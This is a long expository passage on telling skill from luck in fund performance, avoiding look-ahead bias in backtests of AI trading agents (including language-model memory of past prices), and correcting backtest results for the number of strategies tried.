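These two figures show why skill can exist and still be of little use to an investor choosing a fund. If every fund had the average error, luck alone would spread the estimates by 3.4 points, and luck and skill together would spread them by √(3.4² + 1.25²), or 3.6 points. If a fund's estimated alpha were 5 percent a year, its likely true alpha would be only about 0.6 percent, and the rest would be luck. A typical fund would need a record about 28 times as long as its own to show that a true alpha of 1.25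 percent was above zero. The average record in the study was a little over nine years.

### Disputes over the size of the skilled minority

Robert Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar method in 2006 and found a substantial fraction of skilled managers. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on data in which they had set the amount of skill themselves. The 2006 method found skill far too often when there was none. The Fama–French method too often missed real skill, because it gave some young funds very few months of returns in a simulation, which produced extremely high t-statistics and set the bar for real funds too high.

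In a five-year test at the 10 percent significance level, the Fama–French method detected the skilled group 5.6 percent of the time using the highest t-statistic. With complete records for every fund, the detection rate rose to 22.4 percent. Harvey and Liu attribute most of the remaining difficulty to the data. The best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94, but the luckiest unskilled fund reached 2.65 and had a higher estimated alpha. When Harvey and Liu applied corrected versions of the method to real funds, the evidence for skill was stronger than in one of the two earlier studies and weaker than in the other.

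*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) sorts funds into skilled, unskilled and zero-alpha groups using p-values. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as far from zero. Funds with a true alpha of zero have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds bunch near 0. Suppose 300 funds out of 1,000 have p-values above 0.6. That range covers 40 percent of the scale, so there should be about 750 zero-alpha funds. At the 5 percent level, about 19 of those will look skilled by luck, so if 25 funds look skilled, only about 6 of them are.

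Barras and colleagues used this method to estimate that 75 percent of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses. A significant share of funds were skilled before 1996, but almost none were by 2006.

The 75 percent figure probably includes many funds whose skill the test missed. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) ran simulations in which some funds had true alphas of plus or minus 2 percent a year, large enough to matter to an investor. The test placed 65 percent of those funds in the zero-alpha group. "Zero-alpha" in such a study is therefore best read as "too close to zero for this record to show".

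Skill is easier to tell from luck among day traders, because they trade often and researchers can follow huge numbers of them. Using data from 1992 to 2006, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2014), in *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, ranked day traders in Taiwan by their returns in one year and then measured how they did in the next. The top 500 went on to earn about 38 basis points a day after fees. Luck in the ranking year can't explain those profits, because they were measured the following year. The study is good evidence that trading skill exists, but fewer than 1 percent of all day traders could reliably make money after fees, so a day trader picked at random is unlikely to have it.

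### Do winners keep winning?

Investors often look for persistence, the tendency of funds that did well in one period to do well in the next. The year-end 2025 *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed the 334 large-company US funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 4.5 percent stayed there in each of the next four years, while chance would give 6.25 percent (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck.

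That reading is too strong, because the gap between 15 funds and the 21 that chance predicts is small and could be an accident. Some funds also merged or closed, and the 6.25 percent doesn't account for them. Even a skilled manager would often fail this test. If her information ratio is 0.5, she beats her benchmark in about 69 percent of years, so her chance of doing it four years in a row is only 23 percent. Similarly, Fama and French argue that a ranking based on a short record mostly reflects luck, so it would show little persistence even if some managers were skilled.

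A different starting year reverses the result. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49 percent stayed there through 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25 percent expected by chance. Of those in the top half in 2021, 59 percent were still there after 2022 but only 7 percent after 2023. More than 170 managers are unlikely to lose their skill in the same year, so the drop suggests that a style of investing went out of favour. The scorecard ranks returns without removing the effects of exposures such as investment style, so a lasting trend can look like skill, and its reversal can make a skilled manager's earlier returns look like luck.

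Longer periods don't settle whether funds' results come from skill or luck. About 40 percent of the large-company funds in the top half from 2015 to 2020 were in the top half again over the next five years. Ganti and colleagues compare this with the 50 percent expected by chance, but a quarter of the original group had merged, closed or changed style. Among the rest, 53 percent repeated. The equivalent figure for small-company funds was 20 percent, far below chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard* has similarly conflicting results. In five of seven categories, more funds than expected by chance stayed in the top quarter for three years, but in all seven, fewer than expected stayed in the top half over two five-year periods.

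### Why skill may leave no trace in returns

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green published the main theoretical reply to persistence tests in 2004. They argue that skilled managers would not keep beating their benchmarks even if their skill never changed. In Fama and French's summary of the model, each manager has a fixed ability to earn alpha before costs, but costs rise faster and faster as the fund grows. Investors estimate the manager's ability from her returns. They add money to a fund that they expect to beat its benchmark after costs, until the growing costs have used up the advantage, and they withdraw money from funds that they expect to fall short.

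Ben's early success as a fund manager attracted more money from investors, and his alpha shrank as his fund grew. A persistence test would rank him among the winners while the fund was small and near the middle later, so someone relying on the test would wrongly put his early success down to luck.

If Berk and Green are right, investors can't judge whether managers are skilled from a lack of persistence in returns. Skill would show instead in the money a fund adds, and Berk and van Binsbergen did find differences in that measure lasting up to ten years. Barras and colleagues' finding that most funds have an alpha of zero after expenses also fits the model, but their test misses so many real alphas that it would produce a similar result even if the model were wrong.

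Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. The model predicts that investors break even on average after costs, but they found an alpha between −0.8 and −1.1 percent a year, depending on the factors, when they weighted the funds by size. They also object on accounting grounds that active investors can't beat the market as a group, even before costs, because all investors together own the whole market. Active funds can have a positive alpha only if other active investors lose the same amount, and before expenses the funds' combined alpha was close to zero.

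This is evidence against the claim that investors move their money until every fund breaks even. It is weaker evidence against the idea that growth reduces a good manager's returns. Fama and French found that the winners among larger funds were less impressive, but they hesitate to attribute this to size because the worst large funds were at least as bad as the worst small ones.

Berk and Green's reply also applies only to managers whose funds have grown. The AI agents in Wang's tests received no deposits from investors, so inflows cannot explain why an agent would do well in one period and badly in the next.

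## Running a backtest that cannot see the future

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 31 years of live trading to have a good chance of showing that its returns are not just luck. A backtest can cover the same period in an afternoon, but look-ahead can make its result badly wrong. Look-ahead is the use of information that did not exist, or was not public, at the simulated moment. A strategy that trades on tomorrow's news will have excellent returns, and the returns alone won't reveal the error. The researcher has to keep such information out at every step, from the choice of assets to the price of each trade.

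### Choosing the assets

The backtest needs a list of the assets that a trader could have bought on each simulated date, including those that later vanished. Leaving out the failures is called survivorship bias. Suppose a market had 100 companies in 2010, and by 2020 ten had gone bankrupt while the other 90 had doubled in value. An equal investment in all 100 would have gained 80 percent, but a backtest on only the survivors would show a gain of 100 percent even if the trader had no skill.

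Using today's members of an index has a similar effect, because companies often join after their shares have risen. Wang's list of today's largest companies has this problem. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents FINSABER, a testing framework that avoids this by using the index members from each period, including shares that have since left the exchange. A backtest that includes such shares also needs a rule for what their holders received, which may be cash after a takeover or nothing after a bankruptcy.

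Less obvious filters can also introduce look-ahead. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers of FinCon, an AI trading system, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. A company could therefore qualify because of news that came out during the test. A short, fixed list of assets is acceptable if the researcher chooses it using only information from before the test and makes no claims about other assets.

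### Timing the news and the trade

A backtest needs the time at which each item of information became public, not just the date of the event it describes. A company whose quarter ends on 31 March may publish its results in late April and correct them in June. The backtest must trade on information at a price that was available after it came out.

Wang uses a simple trading rule for 2026 to show what can go wrong. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells the share short, betting that the price will fall. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date and trade at that day's close. The New York market normally closes at 16:00, so a backtest that does this would trade on a 16:05 headline at a price set five minutes before the news. If the share closed at $100 and opened the next morning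 at $104, the backtest would record a 4 percent gain that nobody trading on the headline could have made.

The table gives the rule's average return per trade in basis points.

| | Matched by date, traded at that day's close | Matched by publication time, traded at the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 (444 trades) | −6.7 (458 trades) |
| 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

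If each of the 178 late headlines led to one trade, those trades earned 18,334 basis points in the faulty backtest, more than the whole rule's 14,208. The other 266 trades lost about 15.5 basis points on average, so all of the profit came from impossible trades.

The two columns differ in the timing of the news and the price of the trade. Wang also tested timing alone, by showing AI agents the evening's headlines before they decided but still filling their orders at the next open. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower on average than without the early headlines, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to +1.9. Early news didn't measurably help the agents when their orders were filled at the next open.

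Other kinds of news gave similar results. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of subject and direction, such as bad earnings news, and measured the next day's return relative to the S&P 500 fund. Five combinations had a t-statistic of at least 2 when Wang matched headlines by date and measured returns from that day's close, but none did when Wang matched them by publication time and measured from the next open.

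Some items have a date but no time. Wang treats them as published at the end of that day. This may delay some news by a few hours, but it is safer than showing an item too early.

### Charging costs and recording orders

The backtest should charge every trade for commission, the spread and market impact. FINSABER charges a commission of $0.0049 per share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order. The minimum is about 20 basis points of a $500 order, but the commission on 500 shares at $100 each is $2.45, or about half a basis point. The spread is the gap between the buying and selling prices, so a trader who buys at $100.02 and immediately sells at $99.98 loses 4 basis points.

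Besides charging for market impact, Wang limits each order to 1 percent of the stock's average daily trading volume. Without a limit like this, a backtest can buy more shares than were for sale. Backtests of strategies that borrow money or sell short also need to include financing costs.

Trading costs can reduce how much evidence a record of returns provides. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of cooperating AI agents, that covered five stocks over one year and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. For its expected t-statistic to reach 1.96, a strategy needs about 21 years of returns if its true ratio is 0.43 and about 79 years if it is 0.22.

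The researcher should save every order with its time, price and cost, along with the information the strategy received before placing it. Wang saved each model's replies and used them to reproduce every trade in his 91 runs. Other people can then check the results without running the models again, which would cost money and might give different answers.

### Replaying the test with a random future

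Saved replies also make it possible to search for look-ahead that the researcher overlooked. Wang's check works as follows:

- It picks a cut day in the middle of the test period.
- It replaces every price and headline after that day with random ones.
- It replays the model's saved replies and rebuilds the information that the model would have received.
- It compares this with the original information up to the cut day. Any difference means that something from after the cut had reached the model too early.

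To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, such as showing the model the next day's return. With the original cut days, the check missed 12 of the 48 leaks. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in 2026 none of the cut days fell on a decision day, so the check missed leaks lasting a single day. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered code.

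This check can find errors in the data and code, but not knowledge inside the model, because it reuses the old replies.

### What the model remembers

A language model learns from text written up to some date, called its training cutoff. If that text includes articles about Nvidia's rise in 2023, the model may use that information in a backtest of 2023, even if every headline in the test has the right timestamp. A conventional trading rule can also benefit from hindsight, because a person may design it after seeing the data, but a language model can have memorized thousands of particular prices and events.

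Wang measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows, without giving it any market data. He compared its guesses with the real moves using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rank the stocks in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For windows in 2022, the correlation was 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.51 to 0.80. For windows after the model's training cutoff, it was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

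Models can also remember economic data. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Hiding details and telling it to respect the historical date did not prevent this.

A model may remember a period without using what it remembers. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna market data and asked for forecasts, adding the companies' names did not make the forecasts more accurate. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more than agents that didn't, but in 38 of the pairs they also had higher betas, meaning more exposure to the market. They showed no sign of picking better stocks. Wang warns that the result may differ for agents facing other questions.

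### Returns before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that memory explains much of the success of published AI traders. The researchers ran five trading systems on GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023. They tested the systems on Nasdaq 100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose 13.8 percent in the first period and 13.4 percent in the second, but the systems' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower. For example, a system that had made 40 percent in 2021 would have made 11 to 20 percent in 2024.

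The returns may be lower because the model hadn't memorized the later period or because the market changed. Two markets can rise by the same amount but differ in which companies lead and in whether the rise is steady or comes in a few jumps. Li, Zeng and colleagues used only one period on each side of the cutoff, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues make the same point about all such comparisons.

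A researcher can help separate the effects of memory and market conditions by also running a simple rule with no memory before and after the model's training cutoff. If an agent's return falls from 30 to 12 percent while a trend-following rule's falls from 25 to 10 percent, the market probably became harder for both. If the rule still earns 25 percent, memory becomes a more likely explanation for the agent's decline. The researcher can also test models with different cutoffs over the same months, although the models may also differ in ability.

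*Profit Mirage* includes three further tests:

- Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the information given to the five systems, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the systems paid little attention to the information, but a model with a fixed good opinion of Nvidia would behave in the same way without remembering any particular date.
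- They asked three models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85 percent for questions about prices to 93 percent for questions about how shares reacted to events. This shows that the models remembered a lot, but not that they used it to trade.
- They trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and then tested them on the first half of 2022, so the test data were part of the training data. One model's accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent and the other's from 55 to 77. On data outside the training set, their accuracy fell by about a fifth.

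The training experiment is the clearest evidence that memory can improve backtest results, because it changed only the training and kept the same model and months. It doesn't show how much of the five systems' returns in 2021 came from memory. Li, Zeng and colleagues also have a reason to emphasise the problem, because they propose a remedy for it, in which the model writes a trading program instead of choosing the trades.

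Li, Kim and colleagues found that published results also depended on the choice of stocks and months. FinMem, one of the five systems in *Profit Mirage*, had gained 62 percent on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, according to its developers. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, it gained 5 percent with GPT-4o and 20 percent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both versions still did much better than holding the shares, which lost 20 percent, but on Netflix both did worse than holding.

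They then ran FinMem and another system, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024 with a wider choice of stocks. The table gives average yearly returns in percent, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

| Stocks in each period | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 6.7 (0.32) | −0.1 (−0.25) | 4.5 (0.09) |
| Recent winners | 9.9 (0.38) | 3.6 (0.03) | 14.0 (0.10) |

FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. FINSABER restricts the information a system receives but doesn't remove the model's memory, and nearly all of the 20 years came before the GPT-4o models' cutoff. Any help from memory should have made the systems look better, so their weak results are stronger evidence against them than the same results would be in a test free of memory.

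### Limiting the effect of memory

Hiding names and dates is the easiest remedy. Wang replaced companies' names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled prices to start at 100. He also masked well-known people and products in the headlines. A model may still recognise the period from price movements, since a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days closely resembles early 2020. Hiding names also removes knowledge that a real trader would have, such as what a company makes.

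*MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI agents that divide money among asset classes, found that hiding dates did not remove the agents' advantage before the cutoff. With dates hidden, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month on the study's utility score before the cutoff, and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. With dates shown, it led by 0.08 points before the cutoff and trailed by 0.08 afterwards. The model may have recognised the earlier period without its dates, or the later period may have been harder for other reasons.

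Testing only on data from after the cutoff is more reliable. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends starting after the model's release date, because the stated cutoff is often vague and the model may know about later events. But this leaves a short record. If a model came out six months ago, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only about 0.7. The test also covers only recent market conditions, and each new model requires waiting for new data to accumulate.

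Developers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. This lets them test it on older markets, including crashes, but Xu and colleagues note that it depends on reliable dates for the training text. A web page dated 2015 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2020. A ten-year backtest also needs either a series of models or a single model that becomes increasingly out of date. The result applies to those models, and may be a poor guide to the commercial model that an investor wants to use.

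Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to suppress memory while the model writes its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data, and the other contains no data but encourages the model to recall what happened. Language models give every possible next word a score, and FinCAD combines the scores from the two prompts as

(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory,

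where α here is the strength of the correction, not a return. Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2.0 and "sell" at 1.5 with the data, and at 3.0 and 0.5 from memory. With α at 0.5, "buy" gets 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, and "sell" gets 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0. The model now prefers to sell. FinCAD makes α larger when the model is unusually confident about a company on a particular date. If the model is equally confident on all dates, it may just have a good opinion of the company, and FinCAD makes little or no correction.

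On five large US stocks from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD reduced the final value of portfolios run by the model Qwen2.5-14B by 45 percent on average. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD left three of the five portfolios unchanged and slightly raised the value of the other two. Removing the model's memory of the earlier period should produce this pattern.

Li, Wang and Ma also ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and compared this with their ranking in 2025:

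| Method used for 2010–2020 | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |
| Hiding names | 0.55 |
| Instruction to ignore later events | 0.48 |

The uncorrected backtests already ranked the models fairly well, so memory may inflate returns more than it changes the ranking. The improvement from FinCAD is small, and the comparison rests on a single later year. Li, Wang and Ma say the method removes only part of the memory. It also lowered one model's score on a school mathematics test by 21 percentage points. They tested only fairly small models, and the method needs access to the model's scores for each possible next word, which many commercial services don't provide.

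Measuring the effect of memory may be easier than removing it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes asking the model to recall whether each outcome was up or down, then testing whether its forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. If forecasts are right 70 percent of the time for outcomes the model seems to recall and 52 percent for the rest, the difference is a sign of look-ahead. The comparison can use a single period, so it doesn't depend on the market staying the same after the model's training cutoff.

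### What published studies report

Xu and colleagues checked whether 18 papers on AI trading reported enough for readers to judge their results. The table leaves out papers to which a question did not apply.

| Subject | Papers | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
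| Costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

The criteria are strict because a paper had to meet them in all of its relevant experiments. To meet the cost criterion, for example, it had to give figures for commission and at least one other cost of trading or holding assets. Xu and colleagues found no backtest that reconstructed past lists of assets or explained what happened to shares that disappeared. They also looked for separate results from at least two kinds of market, such as a rising and a falling one. They report four papers that met this condition in their text, but six in their table.

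Xu and colleagues chose papers to cover different designs rather than at random, so the counts can't show how common these gaps are in the field. They also judged only what the papers reported and did not rerun the systems, so a missing detail doesn't prove that a result is false. But many of the records would be weak evidence even with perfect reporting. Of the ten papers with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year, and few strategies can be shown to work in so short a time.

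## Correcting a backtest for the number of strategies tried

A backtest that uses only information available at the time and accounts for every cost can still mislead an investor, because the researcher may have run many backtests and reported the best one. The trader who tried forty versions of her rule would probably have found an impressive one even if all forty were worthless. To judge her best version, her employer needs to know how good the best of forty worthless rules would look.

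### The best of many worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for this. If N independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and the backtest covers y years, then

expected best yearly ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y.

Here e is about 2.718 and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. Z⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For 100 strategies and five years, the calculation goes as follows:

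- 1 − 1/100 is 0.99, and Z⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. Only one draw in 100 from the bell curve is higher.
- 1 − 1/(100 × 2.718) is 0.99632, and Z⁻¹(0.99632) is 2.680.
- The best of 100 draws is most often close to the first number, but it is sometimes much higher, so its average lies 0.577 of the way towards the second: 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 = 2.53.
- That figure is in standard errors. The standard error of a yearly ratio over five years is 1/√5, or 0.447, when the true ratio is zero. The expected best ratio is therefore 2.53 × 0.447, or 1.13.

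| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio over five years | Years of data that keep the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone rises quickly over the first few strategies tried and then more slowly. With five years of data, a researcher can try only about 45 independent strategies before the best of them is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if all are worthless. Even a simple rule can have that many versions, since seven settings with two options each give 128.

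Bailey and colleagues also searched for a monthly trading rule in 1,000 randomly generated daily prices. They tried 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, direction and stop-loss (the loss at which the position is closed). The best combination bought on the eleventh business day of each month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27 over about four years, which would have been significant at the 1 percent level in a test that did not correct for the number of combinations tried.

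If all 8,800 combinations had been independent, the formula would have given a predicted best ratio of about 1.9. The actual best ratio is close to what 100 independent rules would produce, because many of the combinations made nearly the same trades. This is only one random series, but it shows why the number of backtests can overstate how many independent strategies were tried.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

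Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. It needs the winner's returns and a record of the Sharpe ratios of everything else the researcher tried. The researcher then

- counts the trials and measures the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios;
- multiplies that standard deviation by the expression in square brackets above, which gives the bar;
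- subtracts the bar from the winner's ratio and divides the difference by the standard error of the winner's ratio, including the correction for skewness and kurtosis;
- looks up the share of the bell curve that lies below the result. This share is the deflated Sharpe ratio. It runs from 0 to 1, and users commonly require 0.95.

Gencay, an independent researcher, applied the test to an AI system that searches for strategies. GPT-4.1 built 100 strategies from a fixed list of signals, and a program backtested the 99 valid ones on large US stocks from 2017 to 2021. The program also recorded every trial, so the count didn't depend on anyone's memory. Including a few reference strategies, there were 102 trials in total.

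The best strategy traded on recent price moves and volume, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The benchmark, calculated from the spread of the recorded ratios, was 1.21. The strategy exceeded this by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the required 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It made 4.7 percent in total over those years, while holding all the stocks in equal amounts made 40.8 percent.

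The number of strategies tried changes a strategy's score even when its returns stay the same. Holding all the stocks had a ratio of 1.15 in the earlier period. It scored 0.99 when Gencay tested it as a single strategy chosen in advance, but only 0.45 against the threshold set by the model's 102 trials. A researcher who names one strategy before seeing any results therefore has a much lower threshold to meet than one who searches through many, though the strategy still has to work. Gencay entered his own rule for trading gold as a single trial. It made 34 percent from 2007 to 2016 and then lost 13 percent from 2017 to 2025, while gold itself gained 257 percent.

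The formula tests whether the strategy's true ratio exceeds the bar, a harder condition than exceeding zero, so a score of 0.86 does not mean there is a 14 percent chance that the winner was just lucky. Another method, by Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, adjusts the p-value for the number of tests. CFA Institute (2016) summarises it and notes that a t-statistic of 2, suitable for a single test, may be too low after many. The simplest such adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of trials. Gencay's winner had a t-statistic of 1.69 × √5, or 3.8, and a p-value of about 0.00016. Multiplying this by 102 gives 0.016, which passes the usual 5 percent test.

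The two methods disagree about the same backtest, so a report that a strategy "survived correction" means little unless it names the correction. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) likewise finds that the reduction in a Sharpe ratio depends heavily on both the method and the number of trials. The strategy's later returns don't settle which method gave the right result. Four years of them gave a 95 percent interval for the Sharpe ratio from −0.80 to 1.14, which is hard to reconcile with a true ratio of 1.69 but is consistent with either 0.5 or zero.

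Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, whose best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33. The winners of five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all made money from 2022 to 2025, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but their deflated ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. They are weaker evidence than five successes would normally be, because all five strategies were of the same type and traded through the same four years. Holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 over those years, so the winners did little better.

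### What counts as a trial

The number of trials is the hardest input to get right. Two versions of a rule that differ only in using a 50-day or a 51-day average are close to a single trial, and counting them as two makes the correction too strict. Researchers usually address this by estimating how many independent trials the search was equivalent to. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes an algorithm that clusters similar strategies and counts the clusters. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead looks for overlap among the settings that the researcher varied.

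The way a study counts trials can matter more than anything else in the calculation. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09, below the threshold of 0.11, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials, with the same spread among their Sharpe ratios, would have raised the threshold to about 0.25 and lowered the deflated ratio to about 0.02. This strategy fails under either count, but many others would pass with nine trials and fail with thousands.

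Some researchers correct for every trial they ran. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) corrected its strategies' results for all 545 trials in the project's record, most of which had measured forecasts rather than trading returns. With only 139 days of test data, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, to pass, and none came close. This strict correction protects against false discoveries, but in such a short test it would also reject almost any strategy with real skill.

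For AI agents, the number of strategies tried depends on how the researcher picks the best one. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations and, with five runs of each, 60 results. Picking the configuration with the best average means choosing among 12, while picking the best single run means choosing from a larger set. The developers of FinMem, the AI trader whose gains on Tesla shrank in a later test, chose its risk setting by comparing returns in the test period. They also ran it five times, which shows how much its results vary from run to run but doesn't correct for that choice. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple testing in any of the evaluations they reviewed.

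Nobody can recover the trials that went unrecorded, such as ideas a researcher dropped after a glance at a chart, or failures by other people who used the same data. But an investor who doesn't know how many trials there were can still work out how many worthless strategies someone would have to test for the best one to do as well by luck. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the number is about 45 over five years of data and about 700 over ten. A program that tests one strategy a minute reaches 700 in about 12 hours, though a trader working by hand may never do so.

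### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second method checks whether picking the best strategy in one part of the data helps in the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, call their procedure combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. It needs the returns of every strategy tried, on the same dates, and works as follows:

- Divide the dates into an even number of blocks of equal length, such as 16.
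- Choose half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best in them.
- Rank that strategy against all the others in the remaining blocks.
- Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner from one half falls below the median of all the strategies in the other half. Suppose a researcher has two rules and four years of data. Rule A returns 20, 10, 6 and −8 percent, and rule B returns 4 percent every year. The table uses average returns, though a real test would normally use Sharpe ratios.

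| Years used to choose | Winner | Winner's average in the other years | Other rule's average there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | −1 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 4 | 15 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | B | 4 | 13 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | A | 6 | 4 |

The winner does worse than the other rule in four splits out of six, so the probability is 67 percent. In a larger test, a probability near 50 percent means that choosing the winner is about as useful as choosing a strategy at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a backtest if the probability is above 5 percent.

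The procedure uses real returns, so it needs no formula for the best of many draws from a bell curve, and it works even when strategies are correlated. It needs enough strategies to make a rank meaningful, and blocks long enough to preserve patterns that last for weeks or months. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block would be one quarter long.

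A low probability doesn't mean the strategy will make money, because the procedure only compares it with the other candidates. Gencay's 102-trial search had a probability of 1 percent, although its winner's ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner stayed above the median. A researcher could deliberately lower the probability by adding strategies that are bound to fail. In another of Gencay's searches, on exchange-traded funds, the probability was 80 percent, which was a correct warning, since the winner's ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

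Researchers more often set some data aside and test the best strategy on it once. Bailey and colleagues object that this ignores the number of strategies tried, that different test periods can give opposite answers, and that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the period set aside. The first objection seems too strong, because the number of earlier trials doesn't inflate the result on the reserved data if the researcher picks one strategy before opening it. It does if she then tests more strategies on the same data. The other two objections are valid, and they are the main reason to prefer data that did not exist when she chose the strategy.

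### Look-ahead passes these tests

Both methods assume that each backtest used only information available at the time of each trade. Gencay built a strategy that broke this rule by using the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated ratio was the maximum of 1.00. The test for overfitting can't catch this error either, because tomorrow's prices are equally useful in every block of data. Researchers therefore have to prevent look-ahead in the data and code before correcting for the number of strategies tried. A ratio of 35 would look suspicious, but a small leak of future information that raises a ratio from 0.3 to 1.5 could pass unnoticed.

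### How people's backtests have held up

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known study of many people's backtests. It examined 888 trading algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for building and testing strategies. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its author finished it. Backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5 percent of the variance in later performance.

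Most of that weakness may come from the short follow-up. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11 percent of the differences in the measured ratios. But Wiecki and colleagues also trained a program to predict later performance from many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss, and it explained 17 percent. The backtests therefore contained useful information that the Sharpe ratio missed.

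In the study, the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. This is more direct evidence of overfitting, and it matches the formula for the best of N strategies. But developers with weak ideas may also have run more backtests to try to improve them, so the extra tests need not have caused the whole gap.

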